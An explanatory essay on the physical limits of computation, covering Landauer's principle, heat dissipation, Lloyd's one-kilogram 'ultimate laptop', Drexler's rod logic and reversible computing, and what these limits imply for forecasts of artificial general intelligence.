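# Estimating how much future computers could compute, and what the estimates say about artificial general intelligence

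## What these estimates measure and where they start

The physical limits of computation are the limits that the laws of nature, the properties of materials and the design of machines place on what a computer can do. People have studied them since at least 1961, when the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information always releases a certain minimum of heat. Later authors have asked how small a transistor can get, how much a kilogram of matter could compute, and what a civilisation could do with all the energy from a star. Some of them had artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind, which most writers take to mean AI that can do nearly all the tasks people can. AGI may come late or never if hardware stops improving too soon, but AI may eventually far exceed human ability if hardware can improve a great deal further.

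An estimate of this kind gives one or more of four quantities: speed, in operations per second; efficiency, in operations per joule (the energy a one-watt device uses in one second); storage, in bits; and total computation. The total is the efficiency multiplied by the energy available, and it is the most computation that energy can support, provided there is enough material to build the machine. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, at about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 5 × 10^18 per kilowatt-hour. (CMOS is the transistor technology behind almost all present chips.) A machine can have a high value for one quantity and a low value for another. For example, it can use very little energy per step but be very slow.

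### Bits, FLOPs and instructions

The word "operation" can refer to very different amounts of computation. A bit operation acts on single binary digits, as when an AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is an addition or multiplication of two numbers, each of which may be stored in 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 bits (formats called FP4, FP8 and so on). An instruction is one command that the processor receives from a program, and older computers were rated in millions of instructions per second. Some instructions only copy a number from one place to another, while a single matrix instruction on a current graphics processor performs thousands of FLOPs.

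Converting between FLOPs and bit operations requires an assumption about circuitry. *Quantum dynamics for energetic advantage in a charge-based classical full-adder* (2022) uses an estimate that one FLOP can take as many as 1,000 single-bit operations. At 1,000 bit operations per FLOP, a test system for the American supercomputer Frontier that did 62.7 billion FLOPs per joule did 62.7 trillion bit operations per joule.

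Ho and colleagues estimate from the bottom up instead. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in any one cycle, so they take 30 switches as the minimum for a 4-bit FLOP. Control logic and other overheads could raise that to 3,000. Real chips have a lot of this overhead. Dividing the H100's 80 billion transistors by the number of 16-bit operations it performs per clock cycle gives about 148,000 transistors per operation. The number of gates in a simple multiplier also grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit multiplier needs about sixteen times as many gates as a 4-bit one. Different assumptions about overhead and precision can therefore make estimates differ a thousandfold, even when they assume the same physics.

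### Three levels of limit

*Limits on fundamental limits to computation* (Markov, 2014), a review in *Nature*, sorts the known limits into fundamental, material, device, circuit and system limits. Three broader groups are enough for judging the estimates: the laws of physics, which apply to any machine; materials and devices, which apply to one kind of switch; and architecture, which applies to one arrangement of switches, wires, memory and cooling.

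A limit derived from the laws of physics supports the broadest conclusion because, if its assumptions hold, no computer anyone builds will ever exceed it. Most such limits, however, are what Markov calls loose, meaning too distant to constrain anything. He cites bounds from first principles under which Moore's law, the periodic doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, could continue for another 150 or even 600 years, at a time when the industry's own roadmap projected 10 to 20. He does find one reasonably tight limit. Because signals travel no faster than light and processors take up room, a job that takes one processor T steps still takes on the order of the fourth root of T steps, however many processors share it in three-dimensional space. For a job of 10^12 steps, that is about 1,000, give or take a constant factor.

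Limits on materials and devices are closer to what can be built in practice, but they apply to fewer kinds of computer. Markov puts the lowest workable supply voltage for a transistor at about 0.2 volts. This limits how little energy a chip made of such transistors can use, but it does not apply to a machine that stores its bits in magnets or light. Architectural constraints are tighter still. Ordinary chips, according to Markov, lose 30 to 60 per cent of their energy in wires and in the repeaters that refresh signals along them, and a designer can reduce that loss by shortening the wires, without changing the transistors.

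At every level, an upper bound shows only what is impossible. It doesn't show when, or whether, anyone could build a machine close to it. Forecasting that takes evidence about engineering, and forecasts can still be wrong. Markov recalls a consensus forecast of 10-gigahertz processors for a generation of chips that ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. A bound can be wrong if one of its assumptions is false. A classical rule of optics seemed to prevent lasers with a wavelength of 193 nanometres from printing features of 65 nanometres. But engineers learned to distort the printing masks so that the blurred image came out right, and they went on to use the same lasers for the generations of chips labelled 45 down to 14 nanometres.

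### Landauer's principle

The most widely used physical limit concerns the loss of information. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) derives it from a memory with two states, like a particle in one of two neighbouring wells. The left well stands for 0 and the right well for 1.

Before erasure, both states are equally likely. The entropy of a system with W equally likely states is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, so the memory has an entropy of k ln 2. To erase the bit is to force the particle into the left well wherever it started. One state remains possible, and the entropy is k ln 1, which is zero. By the second law of thermodynamics the total entropy of memory and surroundings cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the memory has lost. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy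 Q/T when they absorb heat Q. Hence

Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. A machine running on one watt uses one joule a second, so it can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits a second.

The H100's distance from the limit depends on how many bit erasures each FLOP requires. At 1.4 × 10^12 FLOPs per joule, the chip is a factor of 250 million below the limit if each FLOP is counted as one erasure, but a factor of 250,000 below it if a FLOP takes 1,000 bit operations that each erase a bit.

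The formula applies only to erasing information, which a calculation need not do. An AND gate loses information because its inputs can't be recovered from its output alone, but a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle avoid the minimum. The minimum also assumes infinitely slow erasure, and erasing at any real speed takes more energy. Cooling the machine lowers the minimum energy per bit in proportion to T, but a refrigerator that pumps the heat back into a room at 300 kelvin uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, show that a machine can record information with almost no heat if it is supplied with blank memory. Preparing that memory also takes energy, which the total must include.

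Experimenters could not test the principle for fifty years because the heat is so small. Bérut and colleagues put a glass bead two micrometres across in water and used a laser to hold it in one of two wells. They pushed the bead into a chosen well over periods of up to 40 seconds and calculated the heat from its path. Longer cycles produced less heat, and a fit to the data levelled off at 0.72 kT, compared with the predicted 0.693 kT. The bead did not always end up in the intended well, so they had to leave the failures out of the average.

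Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, removed that weakness by using a higher barrier between the wells, and measured 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work for complete erasure. They also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way without pushing the particle to either side, which took 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. The control is the most persuasive part of the evidence because it links the work to the loss of a possible state and not to the handling of the particle.

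*Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (Hong, Lambson and colleagues, 2014) reports a test on something closer to computer hardware than beads in water. It used magnets less than 100 nanometres across, of the general kind that could serve as computer memory. Erasing a bit took 6.09 ± 1.43 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin, or 1.45 ± 0.35 kT, and 1.0 ± 0.22 kT in separate runs. The higher value is slightly more than two of its error margins above the limit, which the researchers attribute mainly to small misalignments among the magnets.

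Dago and Bellon (2026), in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, erased a bit for 78 per cent of Landauer's minimum, but they conclude that the bound still holds. Their memory was a tiny vibrating lever, and a feedback circuit created the two wells by switching a voltage as the lever crossed the middle. When they delayed the switch slightly, each crossing drew energy out of the lever and cooled it. The circuit had to store which side the lever had come from, and Dago and Bellon attribute the saving to this stored information, which their heat measurement leaves out.

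Ordinary memory chips cannot reach Landauer's limit. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) counted single electrons in a silicon cell of the type used in DRAM, the main working memory of most computers. The cell stores a bit as charge on a capacitor behind a transistor. Its controls can raise or lower the energy of that charge but cannot create two stable energy wells, so a stored bit is always out of equilibrium and releases extra heat when it discharges. Slowing the process down does not help. The gap to the limit widened as Shimizu and colleagues made erasure more reliable. They think the same constraint applies to much of modern electronics, because most circuits consist of transistors and capacitors, but they measured only this kind of cell.

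### Getting the heat out

A computer produces heat throughout its volume and must release it through its surface. As the computer gets larger, its volume grows faster than its surface area. A cube ten times as wide has a thousand times the volume but only a hundred times the surface area, so at the same density of computation, each square centimetre of surface must release ten times as much heat.

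In empty space the heat can leave only as radiation, and the Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the rate for a perfectly black surface:

P = σAT^4,

where A is the area, T the temperature in kelvin, and σ is 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. One square metre at 300 kelvin radiates 459 watts. A black cube 10 centimetres wide has 0.06 square metres of surface and can therefore get rid of about 28 watts. Enlarge it to one metre at the same power density and it produces 28 kilowatts, but at 300 kelvin it radiates only 2.8. It heats up until the two balance, at about 530 kelvin, or 260 °C, far above the range of roughly 0 to 100 °C in which Ho and colleagues assume that chips work.

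Together, the Stefan–Boltzmann law and Landauer's limit cap the rate of irreversible computing per unit of surface area. A square metre at 300 kelvin radiates 459 watts, enough for at most 1.6 × 10^23 bit erasures a second. A hotter surface allows more erasures a second, because radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, while the minimum energy per erasure rises only in proportion to temperature. However, each joule then erases fewer bits.

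On Earth, air and pumped water carry heat away much faster than radiation does, and designers can add fins and cooling channels to increase the surface area. They can also spread the machine out, but that lengthens the paths between its parts, and light travels only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of an H100. A similar limit applies to data. Markov points out that the number of links into a chip can grow only with its edge or surface, while its capacity grows with its area or volume.

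### From a hardware limit to a claim about AGI

Authors who apply such limits to AGI argue in two opposite directions. Some argue that computers seem close to a ceiling and that AGI would need more computing power than the ceiling allows, so AGI cannot come, or will come late because progress slows on the way. Ho and colleagues, who were considering the training of large AI systems, supply part of this argument. If energy stays expensive and chips stop becoming more efficient, a fixed budget buys a fixed number of operations, and training runs beyond some size become unaffordable. They do not say whether AGI would need a run of that size.

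Others start from physical limits that seem far above today's computers. They reason that if physics permits machines millions of times better than today's, there is no reason for AI to stop near the human level, and it could go far beyond it.

Both arguments also depend on how much computation AGI requires, which can't be calculated from facts about hardware. Suppose, for illustration, that no chip could exceed 10^15 operations per joule. A one-megawatt computer could then perform at most 10^21 operations a second. That ceiling would be irrelevant if AGI needed only 10^16 operations a second. If AGI needed 10^24, the ceiling would rule it out on a megawatt but would not rule it out on a gigawatt, because a limit on efficiency limits total computation only for a given supply of energy. AGI would require a total amount of computation for training and a rate of computation for running, and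 better algorithms could lower either. Some authors try to estimate these requirements from how much the human brain computes.

The two arguments also need opposite kinds of evidence. To show that AGI is out of reach, an author needs an upper bound on what hardware can do and a higher lower bound on what AGI requires. To show that AI could go far beyond people, an author needs grounds to think that much better hardware can be built, an upper bound on what AGI requires, and some reason to expect that computation beyond that point adds ability. A physical limit provides half of the pessimistic case if it is tight enough. A distant limit only removes one possible objection to the optimistic case, because it doesn't show that anyone can build hardware that gets near it.

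## Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

In 2000 Seth Lloyd of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to work out the limits of computing without assuming any particular technology. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* considers a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, which Lloyd calls the "ultimate laptop". He calculates that the speed of light, Planck's constant and the gravitational constant allow it to perform up to 5.4258 × 10^50 operations a second on about 10^31 bits.

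### How energy limits speed

To change a bit from 0 to 1, a computer has to move from one physical state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from it. Physicists call two such quantum states orthogonal. Margolus and Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that an isolated system needs a minimum time t to get from any state to an orthogonal one:

t ≥ h/4E.

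Here h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, and E is the system's average energy, counted from the lowest energy it can have.

Ng (2008), in *Spacetime foam*, gives a short proof. A quantum state is a combination of states of definite energy, and the phase of each component turns at a rate proportional to its energy. The overlap between the state at the start and the state at time t is therefore a weighted average of cosines and sines of E_n t/ħ, where E_n is the energy of a component and ħ is h/2π. For any x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). The proof sets x = E_n t/ħ and averages both sides over the components, whose average energy is E. When the two states are orthogonal, the overlap is zero, so the cosine and sine terms both vanish and leave 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h. Hence t must be at least h/4E.

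A single quantum bit, or qubit, can reach this limit. If it has two energy levels, 0 and 2E, and is in an equal combination of both, its average energy is E. After a time h/4E the two components are half a turn out of phase, and the qubit has flipped. An older bound uses the spread of the energy instead of its average. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, combined the two bounds and showed that a system can reach the limit exactly only if the spread equals the average, as it does in this qubit.

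Lloyd then adds up the logic gates of a whole computer. A gate with energy E can perform at most 4E/h operations a second. Dividing the energy among more gates slows each of them down in proportion, so the total stays the same for any architecture. One joule supports about 6 × 10^33 operations a second. A kilogram of matter has an energy of

E = mc² = 1 × (2.9979 × 10^8)² = 8.9874 × 10^16 joules,

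and multiplying by 4/h gives 5.4258 × 10^50 operations a second. An H100 does about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, or 10^18 bit operations at 1,000 per FLOP, which is lower by a factor of 5 × 10^32.

The energy in this calculation is the energy the machine contains, and the machine need not use any of it up. A reversible gate can draw energy from a store, flip a bit and return the energy. The Margolus–Levitin theorem therefore limits operations per second for each joule inside the machine, whereas Landauer's principle limits how many bits the machine can erase for each joule it turns into heat.

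Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. His figure was mc²/h, or about 10^47 bits per second per gram. That comes to 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second for a kilogram, exactly a quarter of Lloyd's figure. The two numbers are close because any rate built from an energy and Planck's constant must be some multiple of E/h. But Bremermann's argument was weaker. It concerned the energy needed to communicate a bit, and Lloyd reports that critics found Bremermann had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

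*Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* (2009) argues that gravity stops the limit from growing indefinitely with mass, and proposes an absolute maximum of about 10^43 bits per second for a processor of any mass. That maximum would make sense for a single chain of steps, since 10^-43 seconds is close to the Planck time, below which known physics is unreliable. It does not obviously conflict with Lloyd's total, which he spreads across so many bits that each one flips only about 10^19 times a second.

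### How entropy limits memory

A system with W distinguishable states can store log2 W bits. Its entropy is S = k ln W, so the number of bits equals S/(k ln 2). Lloyd therefore needs the largest entropy that a kilogram's worth of energy can have inside a litre. Calculating it exactly would require a complete theory of particles and gravity, which nobody has, so he estimates it by assuming that all the mass has turned into light.

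Thermal radiation in a volume V at temperature T has the energy

E = π²V(kT)^4 / 15ħ³c³.

With 8.99 × 10^16 joules in a thousandth of a cubic metre, the temperature T is 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin, which Lloyd rounds to a billion. The entropy of the radiation is 4E/(3T), or 2.04 × 10^8 joules per kelvin. Dividing this by k ln 2 converts it to 2.13 × 10^31 bits.

The temperature is so high because so much energy is packed into so little space. Lloyd compares the inside of the machine to a thermonuclear explosion. A working machine's program would fix its state exactly, so the state would not be random, but to anyone who did not know the program the machine would look like a billion-degree plasma. Unlike his speed figure, Lloyd's memory figure of 2 × 10^31 bits is a low estimate of the maximum, because the energy could take forms other than light, which would add possible states. The error is probably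 modest, since ten thousand times as many kinds of particle would raise the entropy only tenfold.

Dividing the speed by the memory gives about 2.5 × 10^19 operations per bit per second. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the ten-centimetre machine, and in that time each bit can flip nearly ten billion times. A calculation in which each step depends on a result from the far side would therefore leave almost all of this capacity idle. The ultimate laptop reaches its full speed only on problems that split into a vast number of parts that rarely exchange data.

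### The black-hole version

Compressing the machine shortens the distances its signals must travel. The compression can go on until the kilogram becomes a black hole, at a radius of

2Gm/c² = 1.485 × 10^-27 metres,

hundreds of billions of times smaller than a proton. The energy is unchanged, so the limit on speed is still 5.4258 × 10^50 operations a second. The memory shrinks to 3.8 × 10^16 bits, or about 4.8 petabytes, because a black hole's entropy is proportional to the area of its surface. Each bit now takes 7 × 10^-35 seconds to flip, and light takes 1.6 × 10^-35 seconds to get round to the opposite side of the hole. Every bit can therefore communicate with every other within a single step, and the machine has become fully serial.

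A one-kilogram black hole would not last long, because black holes lose mass by giving off Hawking radiation, and small ones lose it fastest. Lloyd puts its lifetime at about 10^-19 seconds, enough for 10^32 operations. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, use a formula that gives 8 × 10^-17 seconds for the same mass, enough for about 5 × 10^34 operations. The lifetime depends on how many kinds of particle the black hole can emit.

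In Lloyd's scheme, the programmer would encode the input in the matter that forms the black hole and read the answer from the radiation. This requires that black holes preserve information, an assumption he took from recent work in string theory. By 2025 he was more doubtful. Reilly and Lloyd point out that the number of operations in a hole's lifetime grows with the fourth power of its mass, while its memory grows only with the square. Errors accumulate as it operates and soon fill the memory. A one-kilogram hole has 4 × 10^16 bits of memory and performs 10^32 operations in its lifetime, so it could tolerate only about one error in 3 × 10^15 operations. They call error correction physically intractable even for very small holes, and they find it hard to imagine, even in principle, how anyone would program one or decode its output.

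The black-hole figures also help to explain the Bekenstein bound, which limits the entropy of anything with energy E that fits inside a radius R:

S ≤ 2πkRE/ħc.

The Bekenstein bound holds for any form of matter, whereas Lloyd's memory estimate depends on his model of hot radiation. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the bound allows 1.6 × 10^42 bits, about 75 billion times his estimate. A black hole reaches the bound exactly, so putting the radius of a one-kilogram black hole, R = 1.485 × 10^-27 metres, into the formula gives its memory capacity of 3.8 × 10^16 bits.

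Later authors sometimes confuse the two machines. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of how astronomers might detect other civilisations, gives 10^17 bits per kilogram as the most that any material can store. That figure is for a black hole, and Lloyd's litre of radiation stores more than 10^14 times as much. A black hole holds the most information possible for its size, but at a fixed mass the Bekenstein bound rises with the radius, so it is lowest for a black hole, which has the smallest radius.

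### What the machine would have to do

Lloyd warns that there is no guarantee anyone will ever reach these limits. To reach the speed he calculates, the machine must turn all its mass into energy used for logic operations. In an ordinary computer, almost all of that energy remains in the mass of its particles. A nuclear explosion releases a little of it, but nobody knows how to control exploding matter precisely enough to compute with it.

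Lloyd also considers a kilogram that stays ordinary matter. It contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei, each of which could store a bit. Electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons would allow about 10^15 operations per bit per second, or 10^40 operations per second in total. This version is more relevant to engineering but still extreme. If each operation erased a bit at room temperature, Landauer's principle would require at least 3 × 10^19 watts, so the machine would have to be almost perfectly reversible.

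Reversible computing does not remove the heat that comes from mistakes. To correct an error, the laptop must get rid of the information about what went wrong, which it can do only by radiating it from its surface. Lloyd calculates that at 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin, each square metre of surface can radiate 7 × 10^42 bits a second. At 10^50 operations a second, the machine overheats unless it makes fewer than about one error in ten billion operations. Even then it gives off 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun. Without a new supply of energy, it would use up its entire mass in about a quarter of a nanosecond, after some 10^41 operations. Lloyd concludes that a real machine would have to run more slowly, so his 10^50 is better understood as a limit on peak speed than as a sustainable rate.

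Getting data in and out is another bottleneck. Lloyd imagines a much smaller memory of 10^23 bits, connected to the outside by a channel carrying 10^12 bits a second. Reading it once would take 10^11 seconds, or about 3,000 years (Lloyd gives 10,000). At that rate, reading the full 2 × 10^31 bits would take longer than the age of the universe. Many channels in parallel would help, but such a machine is suited to problems with short inputs and answers.

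Lloyd ends with a comparison to Moore's law, which he calls "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". A laptop in 2000 did about 10^10 operations a second. Lloyd estimates that it would take 250 years to reach the ultimate laptop if performance kept doubling every two years, and he thinks it highly unlikely that the trend will last. An H100, at 10^18 bit operations a second, is about 109 doublings short, or 217 years at the same pace.

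### Whether the theorem limits useful computing

The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how fast a system can reach a distinguishable state. To get a limit on computing, Lloyd has to assume that each logical operation involves such a change. That is true of classical computers, in which every gate that changes a bit produces a new distinguishable state. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, accepts the theorem but shows that the assumption need not hold for quantum computers.

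Jordan's machine performs a calculation of G steps, using one set of qubits as a clock and another to hold the data. At any moment the machine is in a combination of about G neighbouring clock positions, each paired with the data as they stand after that many steps. This packet of positions moves along the clock like a wave. It is so broad that when it moves by one position, it almost completely overlaps its previous location, and the state of the whole machine hardly changes. Jordan adds idle steps before and after the calculation so that the packet starts with no work done and ends with all of it finished. The machine passes through only about three orthogonal states in the process, no matter how large G is.

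A broad packet also has very little energy. In the basic version, the energy falls as 1/G², while the number of steps per second falls only as 1/G, so the ratio of speed to energy grows without limit as the calculation gets longer. In a worked example with two idle steps before and two after for every real one, a measurement at the end finds the completed result at least 88 per cent of the time. The timing of any single step is very uncertain, but the timings are correlated, so the steps happen in the right order.

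Jordan's machine gains speed relative to its energy, but he does not conclude that computing could be infinitely fast. To become faster in absolute terms, the machine would need interactions between qubits that strengthen as G increases, and he leaves open whether unlimited speed is possible without them. It is also unknown whether such a machine could withstand noise. The simplest version needs an extra clock qubit for every step.

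He suggests that space, rather than energy, could set the limit. If qubits must be some minimum distance apart, and signals cannot travel faster than light, then a gate acting on two neighbours takes at least as long as light takes to travel between them. For qubits 10^-10 metres apart, about the spacing of atoms, that is 3 × 10^-19 seconds. A kilogram with 10^25 qubits could then do at most about 10^43 operations a second if it applied gates to neighbouring pairs simultaneously. That is well above Lloyd's 10^40 for ordinary matter and well below his 10^50.

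*Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (Sinitsyn, 2017) raises a related objection. It gives an example in which one qubit solves a problem faster than the limit allows on classical hardware, by passing through non-orthogonal states.

Margolus and Levitin had partly anticipated this kind of objection. They argued that quantum computers will in general pass through nearly orthogonal states, which allows for exceptions like Jordan's. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, accepts Jordan's conclusion that a realistic bound needs further assumptions about how densely information can be packed and how fast it can travel. Reilly and Lloyd repeat the original bound for any physical system without responding to Jordan. Lloyd's figure still holds for machines in which every step produces a distinguishable new state, including all conventional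 digital computers, but it can't be derived from energy alone for every possible quantum computer.

### From the limits to AI

Reilly and Lloyd also say that training large language models takes megawatts, while biological brains achieve comparable performance on about 20 watts. They attribute this roughly 10^5-fold gap in power to fundamental limitations of digital designs, and conclude that the path to AGI lies in new kinds of computing closer to biology rather than in scaling up current systems.

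Their physics does not support that conclusion. The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits a gate's speed by the energy it contains, not the energy it dissipates, so it does not show, as they argue, that fast computing must use a lot of energy. Present chips are also far from the limit. By their own figure, a modern transistor dissipates about 10^-16 joules per operation. A gate containing that much energy could flip in 1.7 × 10^-18 seconds, some 300 million times shorter than one clock cycle of an H100.

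They also expect accumulating errors to become the main constraint on long-running AI systems. In their theory, an error is a bit that flips by accident. At room temperature, Landauer's minimum energy for removing one is about a thirty-thousandth of what the transistor already dissipates. A bad plan by an AI agent is a different kind of error, and thermodynamics has no bearing on how often it happens.

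The comparison with the brain is also uneven because it sets the power used to train a model against the power a brain uses to run. Training happens once, and many copies of the model can then share the result. Even if the gap were as large as they say, it would make AI expensive but would not make AGI impossible. A system that needed 10^5 times a brain's 20 watts would draw two megawatts, and they report that developers already supply megawatts. Their figures show that transistors could become far more efficient before reaching Landauer's limit, but this applies to digital designs as much as to biological ones.

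### Disputes the bound can settle

*Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) uses such limits more carefully. It starts from Lloyd's later estimate that the universe has performed at most 10^120 operations so far, or about 2^399. A learner that tried every possible explanation, with no prior knowledge, could therefore not be sure of finding one that takes more than about 400 bits to write down. The paper concludes that learners need to build on what they have already learned. The one-kilogram laptop could check about 2^193 possibilities in a year, at one operation each. No improvement in classical hardware would let a kilogram of matter search every possibility for a much larger problem.

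For the same reason, the computing power of a fixed amount of conventional hardware cannot keep doubling forever, and any argument about AI that depends on such doubling is wrong. Disagreements about AGI usually concern improvements far below this limit. One forecaster may expect chips to improve tenfold before progress stops, and another a millionfold. Both forecasts are compatible with Lloyd's limit, because a chip a million times faster than an H100 would still be slower than his laptop by a factor of 5 × 10^26.

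## Drexler's molecular mechanical computer and reversible computing

Lloyd's laptop is a limit that no conventional computer can exceed. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler instead designed one particular machine and calculated how well it would work. His doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), proposed building computers from moving parts a few atoms wide, and he developed the idea in the book *Nanosystems* (1992). Nobody has built one of these processors, but each would fit in a cube 400 nanometres wide and execute about a billion instructions a second on 60 billionths of a watt.

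### How rod logic works

The design is known as rod logic. Two rods cross at right angles, and each carries a knob. The first rod's position determines whether its knob blocks the second rod's knob. A clock mechanism then pulls on the second rod, which slides only if it is not blocked. The position of each rod represents a bit.

Suppose two input rods cross an output rod, and each clears the output rod's path only when its bit is 1. The output rod can then move only if both inputs are 1. If a moved output rod represents 0 and an unmoved one represents 1, the device is a NAND gate, and designers can build any logic function from NAND gates alone. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, puts the volume of one such gate, or interlock, at about 16 cubic nanometres.

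The rods have to be stiff because heat makes them vibrate. A rod of length L and cross-section A, made of a material with stiffness Y (its Young's modulus), acts like a spring with the constant K = YA/L. Its end moves back and forth by a typical distance of

√(kT/K).

Drexler assumed diamond-like carbon with a stiffness of 5 × 10^11 newtons per square metre. For a rod 50 nanometres long and one square nanometre in cross-section, K is 10 newtons per metre. At 300 kelvin, the typical movement is then 0.02 nanometres, or a fiftieth of the rod's width. In a material a hundred times softer, about as stiff as a hard plastic, the movement would be ten times larger, and a blocked rod would be more likely to slip past the knob that should stop it.

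The rod material also affects the switching speed. A pull travels along a rod at the speed of sound, about 10^4 metres per second in diamond, and the rod must then accelerate without breaking. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* considers using apatite, the mineral in bone, which is about a hundred times weaker than diamond. Apatite rods could withstand only a hundredth as much acceleration. The time needed to cover a fixed distance varies with the inverse square root of the acceleration, so each switch would take ten times as long, or about a nanosecond.

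Friction is the third property that matters. Moving rods send sound waves into their surroundings and collide with vibrations already there. *Nanosystems* has a chapter on such losses. This drag increases with speed, so a slower rod wastes less energy per stroke.

### Size, speed and power

Drexler's benchmark processor has a million interlocks, 100,000 rods and 10,000 registers, which store bits between steps. It weighs about 10^-16 kilograms, runs at a billion cycles a second and uses 60 nanowatts. That is 1.7 × 10^16 instructions per joule, which *Nanomedicine, Volume I* rounds to 10^10 million instructions per second (MIPS) per watt.

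If one instruction counts as one 16-bit FLOP, the processor is about 12,000 times as efficient as an H100. If instead an interlock does the work of a transistor, and each operation takes as many interlocks as an H100 uses transistors, a million interlocks could perform about seven 16-bit operations per cycle, and the processor would be about 80,000 times as efficient.

Most of the power goes into the registers. According to Freitas, a gate dissipates about 1.3 × 10^-23 joules per cycle, less than a two-hundredth of Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit, so a million gates running at a billion cycles a second use 13 nanowatts. The gate can dissipate so little because the input rods can stay in place until the output rod has slid back, so no information is lost. A register is a two-state memory like the one used to derive Landauer's limit. In it, a spring pushes a ball to one side, so each reset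 releases about kT ln 2 of heat. Resetting 10,000 registers a billion times a second takes at least 29 nanowatts, about half of the total.

Each processor would give off only 60 nanowatts of heat, but the processors are so small that a cubic centimetre packed with them would give off about a megawatt. To remove heat, Drexler's design pumps coolant through branching channels at nearly the speed of sound.

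### Designing a machine before anyone can build it

Drexler called this kind of work exploratory engineering, and an appendix to *Nanosystems* describes its methods under the name "theoretical applied science". An exploratory engineer uses established physics to work out what a machine could do, even if the tools to build it do not exist. The result is a lower bound on what is possible. If rod logic would work, the best possible computer is at least as good.

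For estimating how much future computers could compute, a design that is easy to analyse is more useful than a fast one. Freitas expects molecular electronics to be 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than molecular mechanics, because electrons are much lighter than atomic nuclei, but he considers mechanical designs easier to understand and model. A designer can also leave wide margins for details that nobody has worked out.

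A lower bound based on a design is only as reliable as the design. Rod logic fails if any essential part doesn't work and has no substitute, whereas Lloyd's limit rests on a theorem. Rod logic still gives some reason to expect much better hardware, because engineers can check the specific design, but the proposal doesn't include a method for making the parts.

This gap is serious because a processor weighing 10^-16 kilograms contains about five billion carbon atoms, and a tool that placed one atom a second would need 160 years to assemble it. A design can be sound long before anyone completes the machine. Charles Babbage designed his Difference Engine, a mechanical calculator, in 1821, and historians built a working one in 1991. But Babbage needed only brass gears, and he had a working section of 2,000 parts by 1832. Rod logic needs machines that can put enormous numbers of atoms or small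 molecules exactly where the design requires them.

Experiments have made only a little progress towards this. Freitas describes a mechanical latch, about 50 nanometres across, that researchers made in 1996 and moved back and forth with a microscope tip. The Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023) comes from a workshop where participants were still proposing basic ways to build with molecules, such as a "molecular printer" that would assemble molecular blocks by position.

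### Computing without erasing

Rod logic uses much of its power to erase the contents of its registers. In 1973 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proved that no computation needs to erase information at every step. In his method, the computer first runs the program forwards and records everything that an ordinary machine would discard. It then copies the answer into blank memory. Finally it runs the program backwards, which uses up the record step by step and leaves only the input and the answer in memory. This takes about twice as many steps, but the number of bits that need erasing no longer depends on the length of the calculation.

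The machine needs gates whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs. One is the Fredkin gate, which swaps bits B and C if bit A is 1 and leaves them alone if A is 0:

| A in | B in | C in | A out | B out | C out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
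| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No two rows have the same output, so the gate loses no information, and a second Fredkin gate undoes the first. Fredkin gates can also do ordinary logic. If C starts as 0, it comes out as 1 only when A and B are both 1, so the gate acts as an AND gate. If B starts as 0 and C as 1, C comes out as the opposite of A, so the gate acts as a NOT gate. The other outputs are the extra bits that the computer has to keep until it runs backwards.

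If each 16-bit operation on an H100 produced 16 bits that had to be kept, the chip would generate about two million gigabytes a second and fill its 80 gigabytes of memory in 40 microseconds. Bennett later showed how to use less memory by doing more computation. The computer stores occasional checkpoints, and after using one to reach the next, it reruns the earlier part of the program to remove the checkpoint it used. A program divided into 1,024 segments needs about 11 checkpoints at a time, but the computer has to run segments 59,049 times, forwards or backwards. That is 58 times the original work, so each step must become at least 58 times as efficient before the method saves any energy.

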